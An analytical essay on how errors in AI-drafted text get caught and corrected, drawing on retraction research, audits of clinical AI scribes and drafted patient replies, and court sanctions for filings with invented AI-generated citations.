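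There is little sign that public corrections on X prevent later mistakes by the users corrected. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) used a final dataset of 57,935 corrections to compare users whose posts displayed a note with users whose posts had notes that were never displayed. An organisation that drafts with AI has more control over its tool than X has over its users, since it can change the tool or its instructions after an error.

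### What admitting an error does to trust

In Freitag and colleagues' experiment, the CBC's retraction lowered trust in the broadcaster by 0.11 points on a four-point scale. It improved the accuracy of people's beliefs by much more, 0.86 points on another four-point scale.

However, staying silent damaged trust even less. Trust fell by 0.06 points when only an outsider questioned the story, compared with 0.14 to 0.17 when the CBC also retracted it. Retracting before the outsider spoke up did not protect the CBC. A publisher that cared only about its reputation would therefore have a reason not to admit the error, even after criticism. But the outsider in the experiment only questioned the source, and a critic with proof might do more damage to a silent publisher.

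Adding outside criticism to the retraction also made it less effective at correcting beliefs. The improvement fell from 0.86 points to between 0.57 and 0.68, perhaps because the vaguer message weakened the clear one.

Correcting other people's claims can also reduce trust in the press. In two Chilean experiments with 1,472 participants, *Studying the downstream effects of fact-checking* found that political fact-checks reduced false beliefs but made people trust news less. Trust fell more when the fact-check contradicted something that suited the reader's politics.

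The best evidence here on errors by an AI system comes from a chatbot study, *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (Sen and Lee, 2026). Sen and Lee recruited 120 people to chat with "Drew", a chatbot that made a false health claim, such as that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. Later, either Drew itself, another chatbot presented as an expert, or a web page corrected the claim. All three corrections reduced belief in the claim about equally. Participants rated Drew's trustworthiness at 5.59 out of 7 when it corrected itself, compared with 4.79 after the expert's correction and 4.76 after the web page's.

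In Sen and Lee's study, participants trusted Drew more when Drew corrected the mistake than when somebody else did. Sen and Lee conclude that only self-correction avoided damaging Drew's credibility, but their design can't establish that, because they measured trust only at the end and had no group in which Drew made no mistake. The reported statistics imply that the comparison covered 102 of the 120 participants.

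It is uncertain whether a newspaper would get the same benefit from correcting an AI summary. Drew had made small talk with the participants first, and some of them took its correction as a sign of honesty. A newspaper's editor would be correcting a mistake made by a tool the newspaper chose, and readers might blame the newspaper for both the mistake and the choice.

### Retracted papers that researchers still cite

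Retractions in scientific journals are a test of public, permanent corrections. When a journal retracts a paper, someone has already noticed the problem and the journal has published a notice. If the correction still fails, it must be because other researchers don't see the notice or don't act on it.

Hsiao and Schneider (2022), in *Continued use of retracted papers*, studied 7,813 retracted papers in biomedicine. They found 13,252 passages citing these papers after the year of retraction, and only 722 (5.4%) acknowledged the retraction. Because the count started the following year, most citing authors had time to see the notice before they submitted their own work.

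In the other 94.6% of passages, some authors may have known about the retraction and failed to mention it, and a passing reference may have had no bearing on their conclusions. But a reader of those passages would still have no warning.

Retraction seems to reduce citations. Hsiao and Schneider describe an earlier study that compared citations of 250 papers over equal periods before and after retraction, and 96% received fewer afterwards. Part of that fall may be due to age, since most papers eventually attract less attention. By contrast, *Citations of microRNA Biomarker Articles That Were Retracted* concludes that retraction was not associated with fewer citations. It found that 78% of the cited papers in its sample received at least one citation after retraction. However, it also relies on running totals of citations, which can never go down, so its evidence doesn't rule out a fall in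 the yearly rate.

Publicity makes a large difference. Andrew Wakefield's paper linking the MMR vaccine to autism was partly retracted in 2004 and fully retracted in 2010, amid wide news coverage. In earlier research tabulated by Hsiao and Schneider, 38% of citations made between 2005 and 2010 acknowledged the retraction, compared with 72% of those made between 2011 and 2018. Few corrections of AI-drafted text will get as much publicity.

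Copies may also go uncorrected. *An analysis of retracted papers in Computer Science* found that publishers had clearly labelled about 82% of the official versions, but copies in university archives may carry no label. Hsiao and Schneider describe a case in which 23 papers relied on information from a retracted paper without citing it directly, because they had taken the information from other papers that cited it. Text copied from one patient record to another can also carry an error forward.

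### Multiplying the four steps

An example shows how losses at each step add up. Suppose that a newspaper releases 100 AI summaries with one error each, and 1,000 people read each summary. All of the inputs are illustrative:

| Step | Illustrative input |
|---|---|
| Someone notices the error | 50% of errors |
| An editor changes the text | 80% of noticed errors |
| Someone who read the error learns of the change | 30% of earlier readers |
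| That person stops relying on the error | 60% of those who learn of it |

For people who read a summary before any change, the share of harm repaired is

0.5 × 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.6 = 7.2%

So about 93% of the harm to those readers remains, even though editors correct 40% of the errors.

The changed text also protects everyone who reads it later. If 600 of each summary's 1,000 readers see it before the change and 400 after, correcting 40 summaries keeps the error from 16,000 later readers and undoes it for 4,320 earlier ones. Together, these groups account for about 20% of the 100,000 readings.

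Finding more errors helps most in this example. If people noticed every error instead of half, the share would double to 41%. If editors worked fast enough that only 300 people read each faulty version before its correction, the share would rise to 30%. Doubling the share of earlier readers who learn of the change would raise it only to 25%.

By comparison, if reviewers caught one-third of errors, as the physicians in Biro and colleagues' experiment did, checking before release would prevent about 33% of the harm. Checking first and then correcting the missed errors would prevent or repair about 47%, provided that readers notice those errors as easily as they would notice the ones reviewers catch.

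These figures also affect the break-even rule. An earlier example used assumed losses of 120 minutes for an escaped error that someone corrects and 1,000 minutes for one that nobody corrects, so a correction undoes 88% of the harm. In the newspaper example, a correction undoes only about 51%. At that rate, the loss from a corrected error would be roughly 490 minutes, and a check before release would be worth about 18 minutes instead of 14. This keeps the other inputs the same, including the assumption that people find half of the escaped errors.

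The calculation treats every misled reader as equally harmed and the harm as undone once the reader learns the truth. But a reader who sold shares because of a wrong tariff date may be unable to buy them back at the same price, even after learning the right date an hour later.

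## Records from clinics: signed notes and replies to patients

Several health systems have counted the errors in AI-drafted notes and replies, measured how much clinicians change before signing or sending them, and recorded how long the work takes. Researchers have paid much less attention to what happens after clinicians sign the notes or send the replies.

### Errors that physicians found in their own drafts

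*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, 2026) describes a trial at the University of California, Davis, in which 31 physicians used an ambient scribe to draft 7,545 notes in July and August 2024. The physicians assessed 356 of those drafts, usually within hours of the visit. They rated each error from 0 to 5 for the harm it could do if nobody corrected it.

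| Type of error | Share of drafts | Drafts rated 4 or 5 for potential harm |
|---|---|---|
| Omission of something the physician would have included | 18.0% | 7 |
| Hallucination | 11.5% | 9 |
| Something said in the visit but wrongly included or attributed | 9.3% | 5 |
| Bias that could disadvantage a group of patients | 1.1% | 2 |

Some drafts had more than one serious error, so the last column covers 19 drafts, or 5.3% of those assessed. One falsely stated that a patient had diabetes. Another told a patient with ankle pain to start taking aspirin, which the physician had not proposed, and a third left out a CT scan that the physician had discussed.

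The physicians had been in the room, which helps in spotting omissions. But the physician who counted the errors in each draft was also responsible for checking it. A physician who overlooks a missing symptom when reviewing a note will probably overlook it again in a survey a few hours later. The 5.3% figure for serious errors therefore leaves out the ones physicians are most likely to miss. The physicians had also volunteered for the pilot, and most assessed fewer than the 20 drafts requested.

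### Error rates under different standards

About 32% of the Davis drafts had some fault. An audit published in August 2026 found nearly the same rate using a different method. Fox and colleagues ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial scribes and had AI models search the resulting 565 notes for errors. They confirmed at least one failure in 31.3% of the notes.

The agreement means little, because Fox and colleagues also found that the figure depends heavily on who is counting and how. They reviewed the possible errors in 115 of the notes again under different standards:

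| Standard of review | Notes with at least one failure |
|---|---|
| Strict instruction, first AI model | 27.8% |
| Strict instruction, second AI model | 54.8% |
| Lenient instruction, first AI model | 96.5% |

The strict instruction was for the model to dismiss a possible error if there was any defensible reason to. The lenient one was to keep anything, even a minor point, that a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before the note entered the record.

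Two clinicians judged separate samples without knowing which errors the strict review had confirmed. One upheld 20 of 21 confirmed errors and the other upheld all 12. They also judged as genuine all 13 errors in their samples that the review had rejected, which suggests that the strict count leaves out many things a clinician would call a mistake. However, the models had rated those 13 as important, and people asked to check a list of suspected errors may be inclined to agree with it.

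Some of the failures would be hard to defend under any standard. Two of the scribes recorded physical examinations in notes of telephone calls. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer about allergies was inaudible, but the note recorded an allergy to aspirin. That error could lead a doctor to withhold aspirin during a heart attack. Another note called a patient "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy, when the patient's name was inaudible. The scribes in the audit had no access to patient records, which would have supplied the names. Excluding the invented identities and dates lowers the share of notes with a failure from 31.3% to 24.8%.

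Notes that clinicians write also contain errors. Fox and colleagues cite one vendor's comparison that found hallucinations in 31% of its AI notes and 20% of physicians' notes for the same visits. A clinic would need both figures to estimate how much risk an AI scribe adds.

The Veterans Health Administration, which runs clinics and hospitals for American veterans, compared the quality of AI and human notes. Eleven AI scribes and 18 clinicians wrote notes from recordings of five simulated primary care visits, and 30 raters scored them without knowing which were AI-written. The human notes scored higher in every case, according to UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026). The gap was as large as 23 points on a 50-point scale, according to epocrates' *AI ambient dictation falls short of human notes in primary care* (2026). Some recordings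 were deliberately difficult. NEJM Clinician reports that two included accented speech, one had background noise, and in another the patient and clinician wore masks.

A small outpatient trial, *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, got the opposite result. Its 18 AI notes averaged 37.06 points out of 40, compared with 34.6 for the clinicians' own notes of the same appointments. The AI notes were more thorough and better organised, but slightly less accurate. Clinicians in the veterans' study wrote from a recording for an experiment, while those in the outpatient trial wrote their notes as part of normal practice, perhaps in a hurry. That could explain some of the difference between the studies, but 18 pairs of notes are too few to be sure.

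Both studies scored AI drafts that no clinician had corrected. A clinic that requires review needs to know the quality of the signed note, which could be better than either the draft or a note written by hand. Without waiting for that answer, the veterans' department is extending scribes towards all of its facilities in 2026, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *How the country's largest health system is scaling ambient AI at speed* (2026).

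### What an unedited note means

In the Davis pilot, the scribe's vendor also supplied edit data for 960 notes. Physicians left 143 (14.9%) exactly as the AI system drafted them. In the median note, they changed 9% of the words. Averages for individual physicians ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%.

Physicians may have read the 143 unedited notes carefully and found nothing to change. In the quality assessment, 68% of drafts raised no concern, so physicians who read every draft carefully and changed only the faulty ones would have left about 68% unedited, far more than the actual 14.9%. If the two samples are alike, physicians edited at least 53% of all drafts even though they would have reported nothing wrong with them.

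This doesn't prove that physicians read the notes they left unedited. By the lenient standard in Fox and colleagues' audit, only 3.5% of drafts had nothing to correct. If that were also true of the Davis scribe, physicians would have left at least 11% of all notes unedited despite a fault that a reasonable reviewer would want corrected, though most of those faults would be minor.

At the 5.3% rate, about 400 of the 7,545 drafts would have contained a serious error. About 60 of those would have entered the record unchanged if physicians left drafts unedited without regard to their errors, and none would have if they left only sound drafts unedited. Taylor used separate samples for quality and editing, so the pilot can't distinguish between these possibilities. Edited notes may also contain errors, as some edited replies did in Biro and colleagues' experiment.

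*Evaluation of an AI Medical Scribe After 236,153 Notes* (Sanmark, Vartiainen and colleagues, 2026) examined a much larger set of edit data, covering 376,596 AI-drafted notes from the healthcare provider Capio Ramsay Santé in Sweden. The scribe recorded no edit for 138,196 of them, or 37%. According to users, clinicians might have accepted these drafts as they were, moved them into the patient's record and edited them there, or abandoned them and written their own. The researchers couldn't tell how common each was.

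If clinicians had become complacent as they got used to the scribe, the share of notes they left unedited should have risen. It barely changed, from 42.4% in each clinician's first two months to 41.2% afterwards. (The paper doesn't explain why both figures are higher than the 37% that its totals imply.) The median editing time also stayed at about 84 seconds. This is mild evidence against growing complacency, but improvements in the scribe could also have affected how much clinicians edited, and a clinician can change the same number of words while reading the rest less carefully. Some of the paper's authors work for the scribe's vendor, though the one who did the statistical analysis does not.

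#### Checking that somebody read the note

Clinicians using the Swedish scribe must wait through a review period before transferring a note to the patient's record, and managers can monitor how often clinicians edit notes. UCSF has no technical check that a physician has read a note. A waiting period would prevent instant approval, but a physician could still spend it looking at something else.

Robert Wachter of UCSF told Medical Economics that AI scribes could colour-code their notes, with green for high-confidence passages and yellow for passages with an unintelligible word or a contradiction. Like the coloured highlighting in the Accenture experiment, this would direct attention to some likely errors. It would not help with errors in high-confidence passages. If a scribe marked the invented aspirin allergy green, the physician might even be less likely to check it.

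#### What clinicians change

Clinicians who edit AI-drafted notes mostly change the medical content. In *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied 200 edited notes by 73 clinicians at the University of California, Irvine. They sorted the 713 edited passages by subject, and a passage could have more than one.

| Subject of the change | Share of edited passages |
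|---|---|
| Tests, procedures and orders | 40.0% |
| Symptoms | 30.3% |
| Medication | 27.3% |
| Diagnoses | 25.9% |
| Medical terms and abbreviations | 11.6% |
| Tone and expressions of certainty | 7.2% |

One clinician replaced "one pump" of an epilepsy medicine with a dose of 500 mg. Others changed a hospital stay to an emergency department visit, or "due to" to "likely due to". These edits are hard to make without reading the passage, so they are better evidence of review than a count of changed words.

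Guo and colleagues did not have recordings of the visits, so they couldn't tell whether an edit corrected a mistake, added something the clinician knew or introduced a new error. Many edits seem to have made an acceptable draft more specific. A clinician who changes "cramping" to "cramping at night" has improved the note, but might not have reported the original as an error. This may be why the Davis physicians edited so many drafts that raised no concern.

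Edit data can also suggest where to add an automated check. Sanmark and colleagues found that clinicians spent 55% less time editing notes of telephone calls than notes of in-person visits, perhaps because telephone notes are shorter. But Fox and colleagues found invented examinations in telephone notes, and software could easily flag any telephone note that contains examination findings.

### How much time is left for checking

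Scribes save clinicians some time, even after editing. *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity* (Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues, JAMA, April 2026) followed 8,581 clinicians at five American academic health systems, 1,809 of whom got access to a scribe, and compared how each group's working time changed. Access to a scribe was associated with 16.0 fewer minutes of documentation per eight hours of scheduled patient care, a reduction of about 10%. Total time in the electronic record fell by 13.4 minutes. Work in the record outside scheduled hours did not change significantly, and clinicians with a scribe saw about one more patient every two weeks.

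The 16 minutes are an average over everyone with access, including people who rarely used the scribe. Clinicians who used it for at least half of their visits saved 27.3 minutes. Most of the clinicians chose whether to have a scribe, and those who expected to benefit were probably more likely to want one. The product may also matter. Rotenstein and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which one scribe reduced documentation time by 9.5% and the other did not reduce it. Mass General Brigham's *AI scribes linked to modest reductions in EHR documentation time* discloses that Rotenstein sits on an advisory board for Augmedix, a company that sells medical documentation services.

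Saving 16 minutes over eight hours of care amounts to one minute per visit if each visit lasts half an hour, so reading each note for one minute longer would use up the whole saving. In *Clinician Experiences With Ambient Scribe Technology*, some clinicians reported that editing and proofreading sometimes cancelled out the time the scribe had saved. Rebecca Andrews, a physician at UConn Health, made a similar complaint in TechTarget's *AI scribe note quality under question as adoption grows*.

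The extra minute could still be worthwhile. Suppose that checking a note takes three minutes and finds one-third of serious errors, the share that physicians caught in Biro and colleagues' experiment. If 5.3% of drafts contain a serious error, then by the break-even rule, checking is worthwhile if each early catch saves at least 170 minutes of later work or equivalent harm. A wrong diagnosis or dose could easily cause more harm than that. But most of that harm falls on the patient, so a clinic that judges its scribe only by time saved will overlook it.

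### Drafted replies to patients

Patients also send their doctors written questions through online portals, and some record systems draft a reply. Clinicians can start from the draft or from a blank page, and they reject most drafts. Having that choice makes it easier to reject a draft than in a simulation where every message comes with a reply to edit.

*A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) covers 23 studies of AI tools that draft replies to patients, seven of them in working record systems. In the pilots that measured how many of the drafts clinicians used, the average was no more than 20%. In one pilot, the share was 17.5% at first and 35.8% in a follow-up that also included nurses. Clinicians in that pilot used only 2.6% of the drafts with little or no editing.

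Neither of the two pilots that timed replies found a significant change in reply time, and one found that clinicians spent longer reading. Garcia, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages*, studied 162 clinicians at Stanford over five weeks in 2023. A reply took a little over four minutes both before and during the pilot. But clinicians can find a tool helpful even when it doesn't save them time. Among the 73 who completed both surveys, the average score for mental workload fell from 61 to 47 out of 100.

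Unused drafts may be part of the reason. If a clinician takes 15 seconds to read each draft and uses one in five, each draft used has to save 75 seconds of writing to make up for the reading. Drafts also tend to be long. In the review by Hu and colleagues, AI replies were longer than human ones in every study that compared their lengths.

A clinician may reject a sound draft because it runs to three paragraphs when "yes, that's fine" would be enough. The rate at which clinicians use drafts is therefore a poor measure of how many contained errors. In one simulated study in the review, about 7% of the drafts for cancer patients posed a risk of severe harm or death if sent unedited.

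These early pilots used GPT-4, and newer tools may do better. In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (2026), clinicians rated draft replies to 51 patient messages. They preferred the drafts from two models run by the hospital to those from Epic, which makes electronic record systems, and expected the hospital models' drafts to need less editing. They still had occasional concerns about the medical recommendations.

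#### Estimating the editing without observing it

Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, tried to measure how much work a draft saves. The Dartmouth team used most of a set of 146,000 exchanges between patients and primary care clinicians to train models. In the tests, models drafted replies to a few hundred messages that clinicians had also answered. The team estimated how much a clinician would have to add and delete to turn each draft into their own reply. The best models reduced the editing by 25–26% compared with writing the whole reply.

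That seems low, but another clinician's reply reduced it by only 24%. Doctors answer the same message in very different ways, so most of the estimated editing probably reflects individual preference rather than mistakes. The hospital did not use AI drafts for live messages, and nobody timed the editing. A clinician who receives a reasonable draft may also accept sentences they would not have written, so the method may overestimate the work.

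In Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, Tim Burdick, a family physician and co-author of the study, guesses that a draft helps substantially only if the physician edits less than 30% of it. He says a physician who has to edit 75% might be faster starting from scratch. Drafts from the best models in the study needed close to 75% editing.

The study also found that models without special instructions or training asked about symptoms in only 2% of their replies, compared with 36% for clinicians. This omission could matter more than wording. The same models offered a medical assessment in 89% of replies, while clinicians did so in 34%. In Dartmouth's example, a 32-year-old woman who took medicine for acid reflux complained of constant nausea. The AI reply suggested she might need to adjust her diet, while the physician asked whether she could be pregnant.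 A reviewer who looked only for false statements might have approved the AI reply. Training the models on what clinicians include in good replies raised the share that asked about symptoms to 29%.

### After the signature

An error in a signed note can reach many people who were not at the visit, whereas an error in a reply reaches one patient, who may write back. Sorin and Klang (2026), in *AI Scribe Safety*, point out that other clinicians read the note, and that later notes, referrals, orders, billing codes and AI summaries may reuse its contents. If a scribe leaves out a patient's shortness of breath, the next doctor may not know that the patient mentioned it. Sorin and Klang give no figures for how often this happens.

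Clinicians copied text between notes before scribes existed. Research from 2010, which Fox and colleagues cite, found that 54–78% of the text in hospital notes duplicated earlier notes. That figure covers all duplicated text, not just errors, but if a copied passage contains a wrong dose, amending the original note leaves the wrong dose in every copy. A doctor who sees the same dose in four notes may also take the repetition as confirmation, although all four have a single source.

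Colleagues who rely on a note have few ways to spot a plausible error. For example, a specialist who reads normal examination findings has no obvious reason to suspect that the visit took place by telephone. The clinician who signed the note is better able to spot the error, but may not remember the visit. Medical Economics has anecdotal reports of scribe users who did not recognise their own notes or recall the patient at the next appointment.

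Patients can recognise mistakes about their own lives. TechTarget reports that one of Andrews's patients said she could try to eat more meat for protein, and the scribe recorded her as a vegetarian. The patient could easily have corrected that if she had read the note. She would have had more trouble noticing a missing diagnosis that the doctor had considered but not explained to her.

None of the scribe studies here counted later amendments or errors that patients reported. A clinic that wants to apply the break-even rule therefore has no good estimate of g, the share of escaped errors that somebody later corrects.

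The number of errors that survive review and harm someone is even less certain. The Davis severity ratings are physicians' judgements of what could happen if nobody corrected a draft, not reports of injuries. If physicians missed two-thirds of the roughly 400 serious errors, about 270 would have remained in signed notes, compared with about 20 if they missed 5%. Some of those would have done no harm, for example because a pharmacist questioned the dose.

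To measure the harm, researchers would have to compare recordings of visits with the drafts and the signed notes, and then follow the patients' later care. They would also need a group of patients whose clinicians wrote notes without AI. Comparing notes with recordings would be impossible for the Swedish scribe, which does not store audio in order to protect patients' privacy.

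## Records from courts: filings with invented citations

Few researchers track what happens to a clinical note after the clinician signs it, but other people always read a court filing after it is submitted. When one of them finds an invented case, the judge often writes a public decision about it.

Legal drafting is also a good test of a gate because the lawyer who signs a brief vouches for it, the opponent and the judge read it again after filing, and anyone with a case-law database can look up a cited case within minutes. The physicians and radiologists in the experiments often missed errors, but a lawyer who looks up an invented case is very unlikely to miss that it doesn't exist. If one appears in a signed brief, probably nobody looked it up, so court records mostly show whether people carry out a check rather than how well they do it.

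### What Charlotin's database counts

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer who teaches in Paris, started a public database of these decisions in 2025, after noticing how little data existed. The database contained 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026, as Robert reports in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026).

Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, includes a decision if the court found or implied that somebody relied on content an AI system made up, and discussed the AI use in more than a passing remark. An opponent's accusation is not enough, though Charlotin makes a few exceptions where the court didn't confirm the use of AI. The database leaves out fake citations with no link to AI. It covers the United States best, because American court records are easier to get.

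The total includes many cases in which no lawyer was punished. In late May 2026, the 50 newest entries covered only 11 days. Of the 43 American entries among them, 19 involved a lawyer, and most of the rest involved people representing themselves. Only two of the 19 recorded a fine. Five recorded an order to explain the errors, and several recorded a warning or no penalty.

Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, counted the American entries involving a lawyer in the database's downloadable file. It found 4 decisions from 2023, 14 from 2024, 207 from 2025 and 361 from 2026 up to 10 October. Vaquill has an interest in a large number because its customers worry about this problem, but earlier counts by other people are consistent with its count. Pfefferkorn, in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, found 114 such cases up to early October 2025. In June 2026, UNC Law Library's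 *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) put the American total at 1,058, with about 40% of them, or roughly 420, from attorneys.

Some of the increase from 14 to 207 may reflect better collecting. Charlotin had to find the 2023 and 2024 decisions after the event, whereas readers now send him new ones.

### Why the counts give no error rate

LexBlog's *What AI hallucinations in law actually are* estimates a rate of about one in 41,000 cases, based on about 955 documented American cases among roughly 40 million filed since January 2023. Those 40 million cases contained some 200 million filings, so the rate per filing is about one in 210,000.

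Neither figure is the chance that an AI-drafted brief contains an invented case. Most of the 200 million filings were probably written without AI, and nobody knows how many used it. The count of 955 also omits invented citations that no reader noticed, as LexBlog acknowledges, and some that readers did notice. If an opponent objects privately and the lawyer withdraws the brief within the 21 days that federal rules allow, the judge may never write about it. Both omissions make the rate too low, by an unknown amount.

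Someone could measure how often filings contain invented citations by drawing a random sample of filings and looking up every citation. A lawyer looked up every citation in one side's filings in a Mississippi case and found errors that the judge had not listed.

### Four signatures and no check

The Mississippi case was a dispute over legal fees between a Louisiana lawyer, Tom Withers, and the city of Aberdeen. Three briefs, one from Withers's side and two from the city's, cited six cases that don't exist. The sanctions order in *Withers v. City of Aberdeen* (US District Court for the Northern District of Mississippi, 2026) describes what each lawyer did, so readers can see where the checks failed.

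Each side had a lawyer from out of state who drafted the briefs and a local lawyer who also signed them. Kathleen Wilson, who worked alone and had no policy on AI, drafted Withers's brief with a program called First Drafts and did not check its citations. She told the judge she hadn't known AI could invent cases, but the judge did not believe her.

Kathryn Williams, who represented the city, was a partner in a Texas firm whose policy required lawyers to verify the output of its research software. She ignored the policy. In her first account, she said the software covered the places where the firm usually practised, which did not include Mississippi.

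Neither local lawyer reviewed the citations. Shauncey Ridgeway, on Withers's side, had discussed the substance of the drafts with Wilson before they were filed, so she had done more than sign a document unseen. But that discussion could not have revealed that two of the cases did not exist, so as a check before filing, her sign-off was still a rubber stamp.

All four lawyers learned from the judge's order of 10 December 2025 that their own briefs contained invented citations, five weeks after the city filed the first of those briefs. Apparently neither side had looked up the other's cases, or if it had, it said nothing. The court found the problem when it came to decide the motions and could not locate the cases.

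After that order, Ridgeway checked every citation that Withers's side had filed since the case reached Mississippi. She found an invented quotation, other misstatements of the law, and one of the same invented cases in another filing. The people who signed the filings, the opposing side and the court had therefore all either missed these errors or not reported them.

### When the draft reaches the second lawyer late

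Local lawyers often sign papers that someone else wrote, sometimes with little time to read them. In the Delaware case mentioned earlier, the local counsel said he had received the brief at the last minute. In November 2026, a magistrate judge found that he and the two other lawyers had broken rules of professional conduct, but imposed $3,000 sanctions only on the other two, according to Law360. In Mississippi, the judge removed both local lawyers from the case and fined them $1,000 each.

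In January 2026, a Pennsylvania judge ordered an attorney to pay a $4,000 sanction for eight fake citations from a leading legal research tool, Mealey's reports in *Lawyer Hit With $4,000 Sanction For AI's Fake Cites* (2026). The judge also required that attorney and local counsel to send the ruling to interested parties.

Leniency may be fair to a lawyer who gets a brief an hour before the deadline and admits the failure. It also weakens the second signature as a check before filing. A local lawyer who doesn't expect a fine has less reason to insist on seeing the draft a day earlier, and an hour may not be enough to look up 30 cases.

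### A large firm's second review

On 18 April 2026, a partner at Sullivan & Cromwell, one of Wall Street's best-known law firms, wrote to a New York bankruptcy judge to apologise for an emergency motion that contained fabricated and misquoted authorities, as Wilbur reports in *Sullivan & Cromwell apologizes to US bankruptcy judge for AI-generated errors* (2026). The firm told the court that its staff had not followed its written AI policies and that a secondary review had missed the errors, according to PYMNTS. Lawyers at the opposing firm, Boies Schiller Flexner, found the errors.

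Two independent checks let far fewer errors through than one. If each finds 80% of errors, only 4% get past both. But the second reviewer may assume that the first has already looked up the cases, and read for style or argument instead, in which case the second check adds almost nothing for citations. An emergency motion also leaves little time for either check. It isn't clear from the firm's account which of these happened.

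### Invented cases in judges' own rulings

A judge is the last check in most cases, and judges can fail too. In 2025, a Georgia appeals court vacated a trial judge's order that seemed to rest on fake cases supplied by the winning side. *It's "frighteningly likely" many US courts will overlook AI errors, expert says* (Belanger, 2025) reports that this appeared to be the first known ruling of its kind. In May 2026, a California appeals court reversed a judgment in *H. C. v. Contreras*, where Charlotin lists both a lawyer and a judge as having used AI. *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (Bloomberg Law, 2025) mentions that the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee also criticized two federal judges for faulty rulings.

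Errors in a ruling matter more than errors in a brief because a ruling takes effect immediately, and lawyers may later cite it as law. The losing party has to appeal to get it corrected, which takes months and costs money.

Invented cases can spread even when a judge quotes them as a warning. In June 2023, Judge Kevin Castel of New York fined two lawyers and their firm in *Mata v. Avianca*, the first prominent case of this kind, and attached a fake case that ChatGPT had invented to his decision. The two main American research services, Westlaw and Lexis, at first loaded the fake case as ordinary text, with links to other fake cases. UNC Law Library reports that within days both services replaced the text with an image and added a warning.

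That correction seems to have worked. Other courts have cited *Mata* well over 200 times, but only one has cited the fake case inside it, and it did so to describe the danger. Retractions of scientific papers work far less well, as 95% of later citations don't acknowledge them. The correction to *Mata* may have worked better because two companies control the copies that most American lawyers read, so correcting those two copies reached nearly everybody. This fake case was also the most famous in the country, and an obscure one might get less attention.

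### Corrections that keep the false law

Even when opponents find invented citations quickly, the correction can be poor. In *Leiske v. Kidd*, a dispute over legal fees in the Delaware Court of Chancery, the plaintiffs filed a brief on 22 January 2026. Their opponents reported fictitious citations and invented quotations five days later, according to the court's *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al* (2026). The next day, the plaintiffs' lawyer admitted using an AI tool to revise the brief and filed a corrected version. It removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate descriptions of the cases, according to Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (2026).

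The lawyers won on the merits, but seven months after the brief, the court had still not decided whether to penalise them. Delaware Litigation's *Chancery Addresses AI Hallucinations in Court Filings* (2026) takes the view that the AI problem overshadowed the win.

In Oregon, a lawyer in *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky* deleted 15 nonexistent cases from three briefs but kept the statements of law they had been cited to support. The judge called this a "coverup". Masnick (2026) reports in *NCOSE Lawyers Got Caught Citing Fake Cases* that, in another case, lawyers for the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, an American campaign group, replaced a faulty brief with one that contained more fake cases.

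These lawyers treated the citation as the error, although the legal rule attached to an invented case may also be wrong. The lawyer has to research the point again to find out, whether the invention is discovered before filing or after. The cost of that research is therefore r, the cost of a repair in the break-even rule. Sometimes the rule turns out to be correct. Williams argued this in Mississippi, but the judge gave her no credit for it, quoting an Alabama court's phrase "stroke of pure luck".

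Other lawyers were slow to respond. Vaquill's *AI Hallucination Sanctions Tracker* (2026) describes an Oregon appeal in which a lawyer's opponent reported invented citations in April 2025. The lawyer ignored the report in the next brief and addressed it only when the judges asked in November.

Some lawyers correct their errors promptly. A firm in another Oregon case immediately admitted to two fake citations and took remedial steps that satisfied the court, according to NWSidebar's *Parade of Horribles* (2026). In a Delaware patent case, the plaintiff's lawyer told the court himself that AI had put errors into a joint brief, as Choe-Groves records in *Disruptive Resources, LLC v. Ballistic Barrier Products Inc.*

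### Who pays when an invention is found late

Opponents spend hours searching for cases that don't exist, and courts increasingly make the offending lawyers reimburse them. An Illinois firm and one of its partners had to pay $59,500 to the firm that discovered their fake citations, according to Bloomberg Law. In *Couvrette*, the judge added a $15,500 penalty to the opponents' fees of $94,704, which were about six times as large. The combined $110,204 is the largest sum in the database for an American case involving a lawyer.

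Nobody reimburses courts for most of the time they spend dealing with invented citations. A magistrate judge in New York complained of having to study the case law on AI misconduct instead of settling a routine point of procedure. In Mississippi, the judge could not decide the city's main motion because the briefs were unreliable, put the case on hold and cancelled a trial set for 23 March 2026. In a California dispute over false citations, however, the two firms responsible had to pay $26,100 for a court-appointed official's time.

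Clients may lose the most, though they rarely had any chance to check the brief. Withers and the city both lost their trial date and their entire legal teams. The Nebraska Supreme Court threw out a divorce appeal as well as the brief containing invented citations, and the *Couvrette* plaintiffs lost their claims for good. Duane Morris reports in *AI Hallucinated Case Citations Prompt Sanctions And Delay Class Action Settlement* (2026) that a magistrate judge fined a class action lawyer only $250 but found him inadequate to represent the class, which delayed the settlement for everyone in it.

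A case-law search would not reveal every invention. ChatGPT made up police testimony in a New Mexico murder appeal, according to The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*. Finding that error requires comparing the brief with the trial record.

The usual penalty for the lawyer is fairly small. Vaquill found that, of the 587 American entries involving a lawyer, 158 listed a sum of money, with a median of $3,000, and 116 listed a professional sanction.

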